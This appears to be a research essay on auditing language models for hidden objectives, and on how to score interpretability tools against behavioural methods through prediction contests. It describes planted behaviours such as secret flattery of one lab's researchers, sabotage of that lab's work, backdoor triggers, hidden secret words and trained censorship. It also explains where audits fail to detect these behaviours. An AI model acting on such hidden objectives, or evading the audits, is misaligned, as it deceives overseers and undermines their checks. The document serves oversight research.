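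| Round | Undesired behavior | Hint or prompting | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An image classifier labels any picture with a small red triangle a truck | Color statistics, among others | 82% correct without a hint, 100% with one |
| 2 | An image classifier lacks training against deliberately misleading images | None used | 100% correct |
| 3 | A chatbot secretly uses a user's private data | News headline about unauthorized data collection | Full hidden instructions recovered without the hint |
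| 4 | A chatbot promises cures for incurable diseases | Ask for a story about a person with cancer | One model wrote more happy endings |
| 5 | A chatbot promotes Tide detergent | Prompts with a relevant context | One model invented Tide-themed companies |
| 6 | A chatbot has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | A "strong hint" | Comparing how likely each model found various texts exposed the loss |

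In round 1, the successful method made small changes to images in the direction that most increased each model's error, then compared the resulting errors. Its accuracy rose to 100% when the team looked only at trucks, the class the trigger produced. Some other results come from too few pairs to mean much. One method picked correctly in 11 of 15 pairs and another in 9 of 15. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% and 30% of the time, respectively.

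Hints weaken the blinding because they carry part of the answer. The round 4 hint was nearly a complete test, because the red team had the auditors enter a prompt it knew would expose the altered model. Success after such a hint shows that the auditors can interpret a revealing response, but not that they could have found the prompt. This kind of hint also helps the behavioral arm more than the interpretability arm, since a behavioral auditor can use it immediately. Anthropic also gave a hint in its game by telling every team about one of the 52 behaviors. Organizers who want hints should give both arms the same ones and collect answers before and after each, so that readers can see how much each arm achieved unaided.

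The weights can also reveal which model was altered. In round 4, the altered model contained add-on layers from its extra training, so anyone who inspected its structure could identify it without learning anything about its behavior. Training the benign twin in the same way on harmless data would remove this clue.

### From a named objective to scored forecasts

An auditor can win these games without being able to forecast much. The method that picked the altered image classifier every time never recovered the red triangle, so it could not have predicted which pictures the model would misclassify. On the open copy of the reward-pleasing model, Shenoy and colleagues' add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors but never the objective behind them. But an auditor who knew only that the model's objective was to please reward models still could not have predicted that it would suggest chocolate in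 an omelette, because that also depends on what the model had learned about reward models.

Auditors can at least state their confidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor two hours, a set of automated test transcripts and five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of those three and below 50% for each benign model. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.10 at worst, while someone who said 60% for every model would score 0.24. However, the auditor was forecasting which models the researchers had altered rather than what any model would do next.

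Anthropic's check on its reward-pleasing model comes closer. An auditor who believed that the model had 47 separate habits would have predicted ordinary behavior on the five held-out mistakes, and one who had found the objective would have predicted that the model would exploit them. Organizers can build the same kind of test into any auditing game:

1. Before reading the reports, the organizers write new situations in which plausible explanations lead to different behavior, with a yes-or-no question for each.
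2. Each team submits its explanations and divides 100% among them.
3. One forecaster, the same for all teams, reads a team's report and estimates how likely the behavior is in each situation if each explanation is true. It also makes forecasts without any report, as a baseline.
4. The organizers run the target model many times in each situation and score the forecasts.

If a team gives explanation *j* a probability *wⱼ*, and the forecaster expects the behavior in situation *x* with probability *qⱼ*(*x*) under that explanation, the team's forecast is

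*f*(*x*) = Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼqⱼ*(*x*).

Many of the necessary tools already exist. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each planted behavior's strength by running 50 scenarios and having a judge model score the responses. Anthropic also built an agent that writes such tests from a description of a behavior, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. In this example, teams predict whether it will praise a flawed plan without criticism. The percentages below are invented for illustration. The last column is for a team that assigned a 30% probability to the correct explanation and 70% to "it flatters everyone".

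| Who asks | Actual rate | No report | "Flatters everyone" | Correct explanation | 30/70 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher | 90% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| Researcher at another lab | 10% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Person with no stated employer | 10% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Former Anthropic researcher | 50% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

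The team with the mixture had the right answer on its list, so AuditBench would count its audit as a success, but its forecasts are no better than those of someone who never audited the model. The wrong explanation describes one part of the behavior well, but forecasts based on it are considerably worse than forecasts made without any report.

Even the correct explanation leads to a bad forecast for the former employee, because "Anthropic researchers" could include or exclude people who have left the company. An auditor could find out which by testing the model on similar cases, or perhaps by finding out how it represents a user's employer. The two arms could differ on cases like this even after both have named the objective correctly, so organizers should include plenty of them and report the scores on them separately.

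## Whether results on planted objectives carry over to ordinary models

Organizers can score an auditing game because they planted the objective themselves. But the models that developers most want to audit have no planted objective, and any odd behavior in them arose from training on a huge mixture of text and tasks. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Planting an objective is the easiest way to get a known answer to score against, but if it leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, a tool can win by detecting those traces.

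The usual way to plant an objective is *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on data about one thing. Cloud and Slocum (2025) gave an early warning about this method in *Narrow finetuning is different*. While planting false facts, Slocum noticed that the models sometimes mentioned them in largely unrelated conversations, which made the models too easy to audit. Two colleagues then used the logit lens and found the facts in the models' middle layers before anyone had asked a relevant question. Cloud and Slocum also give reasons to keep using such models. The last stages of ordinary training are probably fairly narrow too, and a real tendency to scheme might also leave signs in unrelated conversations.

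### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) followed up this observation with a larger study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, of 33 planted models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

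The researchers ran each planted model, and the model it started as, on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They compared the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. If *h*ⱼ is the planted model's activation at position *j* and *h*⁰ⱼ is the original model's, the trace is the average over all passages of

*δ*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ − *h*⁰ⱼ.

The passages were not about the planted topic, so this average would reveal little if planting had changed the model only on that topic. To interpret the average, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model copy a word, and recorded which words came out. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. They also added the average to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model gave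 an answer that included a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave the traces to GPT-5, acting as an investigator, and compared it with investigators that could only chat with the models. Each chat prompt went to both the model with the planted objective and the original model.

| What the investigator had | Found the broad objective | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no chat | 82% | 24% |
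| Traces and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, naming the topic was enough to count as finding the broad objective, but a forecaster needs more detail. One model had learned, among other false facts about baking, that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Someone who knows only that it trained on baking texts can't predict which temperature it will recommend. Traces that reveal only the topic should therefore help less in a prediction contest than in an auditing game.

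Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every training document shares a theme and the network can reduce its training error by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the planted model's activations along the direction of the trace with the original model's. Three models then predicted their own training documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if constantly representing the theme had been making those predictions worse. Almost any such replacement disrupted the third model, so its result on web text is hard to interpret.

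Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none. Mixing web text into the planting data weakened the traces. One web passage for every ten planted documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the investigators averaged no more than 2 out of 5. But dilution can also weaken the objective, as in one Llama model where the one-to-ten mixture removed the traces but weakened the false facts too.

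### One quirk, seven recipes

A diluted model might be harder to interpret simply because it shows the behavior less. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by planting the same quirks in several ways and matching how often the models showed them. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw.) The quirks were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

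The researchers used three kinds of training data: conversations that demonstrate the quirk, documents that describe it, and pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. They used each kind both alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh recipe, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and changed some of the original examples so that the quirk arose during normal training. These seven recipes produced 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each. The researchers made 96 more by *distillation*, in which a clean model from a different family trains on a quirky model's conversations.

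For each quirk, nearly all the trained models showed the behavior at rates within 6 percentage points of the model from the seventh recipe. The table shows how often an investigator that didn't know the quirk could identify it from an activation oracle's answers.

| How the model got its quirk | Success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk built into OLMo-style DPO | 10.8% |
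| Distillation, average over trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Distillation from document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Distillation from DPO teachers | 5.6% |

Distillation cut the oracle's success by 60% on average, although the distilled models behaved much like their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled model trains on its teacher's normal writing, so it doesn't pick up that style.

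No recipe was always the easiest to read, and the ranking changed between quirks, tools, and sometimes the two model families. When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine quirk, scores fell even though the recipe and the strength of the behavior stayed the same. Shuffling the training data changed little, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences, although they tested this only on the baking quirk.

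Mixing in unrelated data was not a reliable remedy either. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's success twice, raised it twice, and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much as possible, but some of the improvement they measured may have come from planting the behavior more weakly. Szablewski and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own comparisons by matching the behavior.

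### Leaks and damage

Planting an objective can also leave traces in a model's outputs, which helps the behavioral arm. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 completions from Qwen versions of the AuditBench models that had been trained on documents, and found that 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. One model did so when the prompt was only "Imagine a world". In a comment on the note, independent researchers describe a tool that collects such traces by sampling many completions and ranking them by how much more likely they are under the planted model than under a reference model. They report that an auditor with this tool found the planted behavior in 73% of AuditBench attempts, more than with any other tool evaluated so far.

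Arcadia Alignment also found that planted models followed instructions less well than the originals and had less consistent preferences. One of AuditBench's developers objected that the benchmark's core results come from Llama models, not Qwen. Another commenter argued that lower scores are expected from models trained to be poetic or flattering.

Such damage can make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* reports that 80 of the *Pando* models scored about 86% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. DPO retraining with the same hidden rules recovered much of the loss, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens's performance correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. The relationship is not always positive. A similar tool detected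 more of a planted medical bias about race in the more capable models, but less of a bias about gender in models with better chat quality.

Organizers can't assume that planted models are an easy test. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails in a simplified setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Their argument is reasonable if planting only makes models easier to read, but the training may have damaged some planted models and made them harder to read.

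### Asking the model and reading its internals

Even on a planted model with no unusual marks, a tool can look useful because it reveals something that asking the model would also have revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder* and designed *Pando* to control for it.

The hidden rule in each of its 720 models is a random decision tree that uses one to four of the ten input fields. One tree, for example, decides whether a request violates a policy by checking the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. The researchers trained a third of the models to give the true reasons after each decision, a third to give false reasons, and a third on decisions alone. The false reasons were always about fields that the tree didn't use, such as the user's trust score. They trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings and kept only models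 with over 95% accuracy.

GPT-5.1 turned the ten known decisions and any tool output into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to make the 90 forecasts. The behavioral method was to start the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue with an explanation. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts, with 90% margins of error of about two points.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
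|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The models with true explanations show how the confounder works. RelP adds 6.4 points over the ten decisions alone, and asking the model adds 8.8. In a contest that didn't include asking the model, RelP's gain would look like a success for interpretability, even though one short prompt could have obtained the same information.

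When the model's explanations are false, asking for them lowers forecasters' accuracy by about two points, while RelP still raises it by almost four. A tool that only picked up the explanation the model was about to give would have pointed to the wrong fields. Forecasters who read the false explanations named those fields more often than chance (21.8% against 15.2%), but forecasters with RelP did not (5.7% against 5.1%). RelP therefore improved accuracy by picking up how the model decides rather than the explanations it gives.

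Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed by looking at what explained the variation in the scores each tool gave to fields. Whether the decision tree used a field explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only about 2% for the logit lens. Which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens, regardless of the rule the model had learned.

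Gradients help, but only modestly. The last row of the table shows a purely behavioral program that tries 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and combines their predictions by vote. It nearly matches RelP on models with false explanations and trails it by about three points on the others. The program depends on the form of the rule being known in advance, which it wouldn't be in a real audit, but its results show that some of RelP's lead came from GPT-5.1 using the ten decisions poorly. RelP's lead over GPT-5.1 alone was larger when there was less behavior to study, at about ten points with only three decisions.

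A coding agent then spent 25.5 hours trying to improve on these tools. It tested 78 variants and gained only one to two points over RelP, mostly within the margin of error.

### Two explanations for the missing uplift

Tools that had worked in auditing games gave no uplift on the naturally occurring behaviors in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the tools have to find. A planted secret appears in the activations as something foreign to the prompt. To find the hidden word in a guessing-game model, an investigator can list the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out one that nobody has mentioned. By contrast, when Gemma misstated a function's range, the cause was the parameter names, which were already in the prompt. Nothing in the activations looked out of place, and the difficulty was telling which of many visible features mattered.

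Alternatively, the tasks may differ in kind. An auditing game involves finding what is unusual about a model, while CHIVE involves predicting whether one particular edit would change one behavior. A tool might be good at the first task and bad at the second, regardless of how the behavior arose.

| Origin of the behavior | Find the hidden behavior | Tell which visible features matter |
|---|---|---|
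| Planted | Large gains from activation differences, but they depend heavily on the recipe | *Pando*: gains from gradients, none from the other tools |
| Not planted | Mainly case studies without an answer key | CHIVE: no gains from three tools that read activations |

Auditing games and CHIVE differ in both the origin of the behavior and the task, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations. *Pando* and CHIVE have similar tasks but study behaviors with different origins. Sparse autoencoders, the only kind of tool tested in both, failed in both, so planting a behavior isn't enough to make a tool useful. When Szablewski and colleagues changed only how the quirk got into the model, the oracle's average success fell from 41% to 16%. The traces that planting leaves therefore seem to explain a large part of the success in auditing games. The task probably matters too, because detecting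 a foreign concept helps only if the task is to find one.

Nobody has tested gradient methods on CHIVE's claims. They may do better there than the three tools did, since they measure how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. But they might do worse than they did in *Pando*, where every possible cause was one of ten labeled fields. CHIVE's organizers would have to decide whether their ban on interventions covers gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change to the input. This wasn't a problem in *Pando*, because the tools ran only on inputs whose outcomes the forecaster had already seen.

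### Building a fairer set of target models

Organizers can plant each objective with several training recipes, including distillation, and match the resulting models on how often they show the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training in AuditBench but did not match the strength of the behavior, so differences between their variants could come from either the training or the strength of the behavior. If organizers want a conclusion about planted models in general, each recipe counts as one observation, so a contest with 40 models from one recipe can't show whether the result depends on that recipe.

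They can also reduce the damage from planting. *How to train your model organism* recommends DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁,

where *W*₀ are the original weights, *W*₁ the planted ones, and *q* lies between 0 and 1. In one model with a medical bias, the bias was about as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, while the model's medical accuracy recovered as *q* fell. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to use. This shrinks the change in the weights but keeps its direction, so a method that rescales the trace before reading it, as Minder and colleagues' does, might still work. The same paper advises against mixing in chat data, because in all six comparisons it made the model's written reasoning easier to tell from the original's. One cause was style: 11.1% of the reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% originally.

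A contest also needs models with nothing planted in them, so that organizers can measure how often auditors report hidden objectives in such models. Suppose an auditor reports a hidden objective in 90% of models with planted objectives and 40% of unaltered ones. If half the models in the contest have planted objectives, the auditor's reports are right 69% of the time. If only one deployed model in 100 had a hidden objective, the same auditor's reports would be right about 2% of the time.

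Models with harmless narrow training can serve as another control. In the baking example, organizers could train one model on documents with false baking advice and another on the same number of documents with correct advice. A tool that reports "baking" for both models has detected only the training topic. A forecaster has learned something about the planted behavior only if they can tell which model will recommend 450 degrees.

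Finally, organizers can use behaviors that nobody planted for research, as CHIVE does. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses open-weight Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. The researchers collected more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions, so they had an answer key without training a model to lie. The models' developers trained them to censor deliberately, but as part of making a product.

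On this test, the behavioral method of asking the censored model whether its own answer was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were similarly accurate and took less computation. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, both methods judged answers the model had already given. To turn this into a prediction contest, organizers could ask each arm for the probability that the next answer will contradict a listed fact. Casademunt and colleagues kept only the 100 questions out of 960 with the least accurate answers, so organizers should draw their questions at random instead.

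Another source is a model trained without one of the usual stages, such as one trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* suggests counting these as test models, and the post's author would class them as natural. Developers often have such models already. The finished model provides a comparison, and the differences in behavior between the two come from real training on broad data.

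Organizers should report scores on planted and unplanted behaviors separately. A combined average would depend mostly on how many of each the contest included, and planted models would usually dominate it because they are much easier to produce.

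## A worked contest design

Organizers can also get target models without planting anything in them by training many agents on a task that two goals fit equally well. Training then determines which goal each agent learns. The contest in this section uses these agents and is hypothetical. Choices taken from earlier studies are cited by the study's name, and everything else, including every forecast and outcome, is invented.

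### The agents

The task comes from Brown and Young. An agent sees a picture of an 8-by-8 maze, gains 1 point for reaching an object, loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach one, and runs out of time after 200 moves. If the object is a red cross, the goals "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward. The contest question is which goal an agent will pursue when one object is red and another is a cross.

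The organizers need agents that make different choices, because otherwise one forecast would work for all of them. Brown and Young produced this variety partly by training agents in two stages of 3 million steps each, for example on a blue ring and then on a red cross. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. The organizers therefore write 300 training recipes that vary the objects, whether there is an earlier stage, and the network's depth and weight decay. They train one agent on each of 100 practice recipes and two on each of 200 test recipes, for a total of 500 agents. The test recipes combine depth and weight decay in ways that no practice recipe does, as in the harder half of Li and colleagues' test.

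The two agents from a test recipe differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training mazes, but they can still behave very differently. In Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks, changing just one of these random factors often moved behavior on the test strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. One agent of each pair is a target model, and the other is a *donor*, whose activations the placebo arm will use.

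Every agent must reach its object in at least 99% of 1,000 new mazes of the familiar kind, a standard taken from Li and colleagues. The organizers replace any agent that fails.

### The sealed shift

An outside group with no stake in either kind of method chooses the shift:

1. The group lists 12 candidate shifts. Each puts the training object's color on one object and its shape on another, and also changes something else, such as the size of the maze or the pattern on the walls.
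2. It privately runs the 100 practice agents on each candidate and drops any shift on which more than 80% of them favor the same goal, since that would leave little to predict.
3. It draws one of the remaining shifts at random for the test and publishes a digest of the test mazes. It gives contestants three others, with the practice agents' results, to tune on.
4. Contestants hand in their finished tools and settings. Only then does the group reveal the test mazes to the forecasters, which it runs itself.

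Whoever describes the shift to the forecasters should not have seen the results of step 2. Karvonen and colleagues took this precaution in CHIVE, where the model that described each edit was not shown the edit's effect and so could not hint at it. Contestants also do not choose which agents they forecast, a rule that comes from Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*.

### The outcome

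Each target model plays 1,000 episodes in the test mazes. The group records the share of episodes in which the model reaches the object with the right shape first, reaches the one with the right color first, or reaches neither within 200 moves. Brown and Young recorded the same three outcomes over 100 episodes per pair of objects. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of each share is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

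An agent may run into an object by accident, as the random program did with coins in CoinRun. The group therefore runs each of 500 layouts twice, swapping the two objects the second time. An agent that always heads for the same corner will then reach each object about equally often.

"Neither" could mean that the agent wants neither object or that it can't navigate the changed maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates such cases by also testing agents on levels where the two goals still agree. Here, the group runs 200 extra episodes with the changed mazes and the original object. If an agent often fails these, the shift has damaged its navigation. The organizers keep such agents in the main score, because dropping them would be a choice made after the fact, but also report them separately.

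### Five arms and one forecaster

| Arm | Recipe and practice results | Recorded play | Internal readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Yes | No | No |
| Behavior | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Placebo | Yes | Yes | From the donor |

The same version of one language model makes the forecasts in every arm. For each agent, it gets 20 requests and the same limit on how much it can read and write. It forecasts in three separate sessions, and the organizers average the results. Karvonen et al. and Zhong et al. also kept the forecaster constant and varied only the information it received.

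In the four arms with access to an agent, the forecaster can request up to 1,000 runs on practice mazes. Every run counts equally toward the budget, including runs in which the forecaster alters activations. No practice maze may contain an object with only one of the two features, because watching the agent choose whether to approach a red ring would come close to running the test.

The internals arm gets the mazes and the activations but not the moves. The organizers also withhold activations from the last layers, which nearly determine the next move. Even so, this arm isolates its type of evidence least well of the five, and the comparison between the "behavior" and "both" arms matters more.

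The base-rate arm could be hard to beat. Brown and Young's model, which predicts preferences from the recipe alone, gives every color and shape a value. Each training stage raises the values of the goal's features until the whole object is worth a fixed amount. If red already has a high value from an earlier stage, training on a red cross raises the value of "cross" less than it otherwise would. The model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 of their agents, and the forecaster in every arm may use it. A similar reason for including this arm applies to contests on language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language-model forecasters often predict from what they already know about the task, and that adding explanations changes many of their answers little or not at all.

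Using newly trained agents also means the forecaster can't remember the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 work out what the parts of several well-studied networks do. During its analysis, the model never mentioned recognizing the task, but when they asked it directly, it could recite the published findings for one network down to individual attention heads.

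### The placebo arm

In the placebo arm, the forecaster gets the same instructions and recordings as in the "both" arm and isn't told that anything is different. But its requests for internal readings go to the donor instead of the network it is forecasting. The donor processes the same mazes, so its readings look plausible.

This arm detects improvements that have nothing to do with the target model's internals. Extra material may make a forecaster think longer or predict more confidently. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave language models written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' confidence, and a placebo control showed that this came from the presence of text rather than its content. If most agents in the maze contest follow shape,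 a forecaster that becomes more confident in predicting shape will score better without having learned anything about the agent it is predicting.

The placebo also detects tools that mostly describe the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested tools that turn activations into text. On Llama 3, the better tool answered 64% of factual questions correctly on average, the same as when its language model read the original text instead. A maze tool that reports "red cross, upper left" would produce the same sentence from the donor's activations.

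Let *S* be an arm's average score, where lower is better. The uplift from internals splits into two parts:

*S*(behavior) − *S*(both) = [*S*(behavior) − *S*(placebo)] + [*S*(placebo) − *S*(both)].

The first bracket is the effect of having any readings, and the second is the effect of having them come from the right network. The second bracket can mislead on its own. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses a similar sham condition and warns that it is not a no-information baseline, because wrong information can do harm. If the donor's readings make forecasts worse, even useless real readings will beat them. The organizers should therefore credit the tool only if "both" beats "behavior" as well as "placebo".

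Using a donor trained with the same recipe reduces this problem. Readings from a very different agent might contradict the recorded play, and the real readings would then do better just by being consistent with it. Sharing the recipe reveals nothing new, since every forecaster already has it. Swapping in a different network is also safer than adding noise to the real readings. Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into real ones and saw little decline until more than 70% of the mix was scrambled.

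A placebo does not make up for a badly fitted program. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a test in which internal signals from image classifiers could not help. They kept the real signals but replaced the record of right and wrong answers with random draws that depended only on the classifier's confidence. A small neural network trained to predict this record still appeared to improve with the internal signals in 308 of 600 trials. The training software had saved the network at its best accuracy, although the researchers scored its probabilities. This stopped the confidence-only network too early, after 18 rounds of training on average instead of 56. A placebo of random numbers in place of the internal signals also produced false gains, in 80 of 120 trials of a second implementation.

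Comparisons with shuffled signals, which resemble a placebo, also gave false gains in 308 of 1,920 trials. Shuffling only among cases with similar outputs lowered the count only slightly, to 293. When the researchers chose the saved version by its logarithmic score, the two counts fell to 27 and 26, and the false gains over confidence alone disappeared. Organizers who use a fitted program to combine the arms' forecasts should therefore tune it on the score that decides the contest.

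The corrected comparison had the opposite weakness. Liang and colleagues added a real but small signal, worth about 0.005 nats, and the comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. The organizers should check for this weakness before the contest by giving the forecaster made-up readings that match a practice agent's true preference 70% of the time. If the "both" arm doesn't improve with these readings, the contest can't detect a useful tool.

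### The analysis

The forecaster gives three shares for each agent: *f*₁ for shape, *f*₂ for color and *f*₃ for neither. If the measured shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, the main score is

½[(*f*₁ − *s*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *s*₂)² + (*f*₃ − *s*₃)²].

This score ranks the arms in the same order as a Brier score on the individual episodes would, because the two scores differ by the same amount for every arm. If an agent always reaches one of the objects and the forecaster expects that, the score is (*f*₁ − *s*₁)².

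Each agent counts as one observation, no matter how many episodes it plays. *CleanScore* (2026) follows this rule, training a small language model ten times under each of four conditions. The estimated effect was larger for one model than for another but still inconclusive, because that model's results varied about four times as much between training runs.

The smallest difference worth detecting is 0.02. An improvement from 0.08 to 0.06, for example, cuts the typical error from about 28 percentage points to 24. If the difference between two arms has a standard deviation of 0.1 from agent to agent, the usual sample-size formula gives 196 agents, which is why the contest has 200. The standard error is then about 0.007, and the possible results look like this:

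| Uplift of "both" over "behavior" | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.016 to 0.044 | Internals help, if "both" also beats the placebo |
| 0.01 | −0.004 to 0.024 | Undecided |
| 0.00 | −0.014 to 0.014 | Any uplift is smaller than 0.02 |

The first row would support the view that internals improve forecasts on new inputs. The stronger claim, that internals predict better than behavior, would also need the "internals" arm to beat the "behavior" arm, with the whole interval for the difference above zero.

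The last row would support the view that behavioral methods do as well as interpretability methods, but only if the "behavior" arm also beats the base rate. If it doesn't, nobody has learned anything about individual agents from their behavior, and the tie shows only that the tool was no better.

No result could refute the third view, because its supporters care about questions that have no answer key. But the contest could produce evidence for it. If the tool gives a clear uplift on the three practice shifts and none on the sealed one, its success did not carry over even between questions that can be checked. That would make it harder to trust the tool on questions nobody can check.

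### Scoring four agents by hand

Suppose the contest had only four agents, and each always reached one of the two objects. The table shows how often each agent went to the right shape first, along with each arm's forecast.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share | 90% | 80% | 20% | 60% | |
| Base rate | 70% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 0.0550 |
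| Behavior | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.0450 |
| Internals | 60% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 0.0500 |
| Placebo | 80% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.0275 |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 0.0175 |

The scores come from squaring each error and taking the average:

- Base rate: (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.0550
- Behavior: (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.0450
- Internals: (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.0500
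- Placebo: (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.0275
- Both: (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.0175

Only 0.01 of the uplift depends on having the right network's readings. "Both" beats "behavior" by 0.0275, but the placebo arm beats "behavior" by 0.0175 with readings from the wrong networks. The placebo arm's forecasts for three of the agents are 10 points higher, which helps because those three mostly followed shape. Without the placebo arm, the result would look like a success for interpretability, because 0.0275 is more than the 0.02 that the organizers care about.

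Even that much is uncertain. "Both" improves on "behavior" by 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0 on the four agents, so the 95% interval for the mean improvement runs from about −0.005 to 0.060. The whole advantage of "both" over the placebo comes from agent 3. If that agent had gone to the right shape in 50% of episodes instead of 20%, the placebo arm would have won the contest, with a score of 0.005 against 0.010 for "both".

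### Safeguards and costs

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| New combinations of training settings in the test | Recognizing a familiar recipe |
| An outside group seals a randomly drawn shift | Tuning on the test, or picking a convenient shift |
| Objects swap places in every layout | Counting accidental contact as a preference |
| Extra episodes where the goals still agree | Mistaking a lost agent for one with no preference |
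| Base-rate arm | Crediting a tool for what the recipe already reveals |
| Same forecaster and budget in every arm | Measuring the forecaster's skill or effort |
| Placebo arm | Crediting a tool for extra text or confidence |
| Rehearsal with made-up informative readings | Taking an insensitive contest as evidence that a tool is useless |
| One observation per agent | Treating 1,000 episodes as 1,000 independent results |

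Computing would be a small part of the cost. If all 500 agents trained in two stages, they would need 3 billion steps. At an assumed 2,000 steps per second on one graphics processor and $2.50 an hour, training would take about 420 hours and cost about $1,000. Li and colleagues trained their parenthesis networks in about 25 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The test episodes would add at most a few percent. The forecasts would take 3,000 sessions (200 agents in five arms, with three sessions per agent in each arm), or $3,000 at an assumed $1 per session. The placebo arm, including training the donors, accounts for about $1,000 of the total.

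Most of the money would pay for labor. If three researchers each spent three months building and tuning the tools, and the outside group spent one person-month on the shift, the work would take ten person-months. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, labor would cost $150,000, or more than nine-tenths of the total. Organizers would therefore save little by leaving out an arm or halving the number of agents.

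Nobody can afford to train 500 large language models, so organizers would have to use existing ones and spend more on finding good questions. In CHIVE, a full set of evaluation questions cost about $3,300 in fees for the investigator model, not counting the cost of running the target models. Each investigation cost $1.90, of which $0.96 paid for the experiments and $0.75 for five separate checks of the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues think one check would probably have been enough, which would have saved about $0.60 per investigation.
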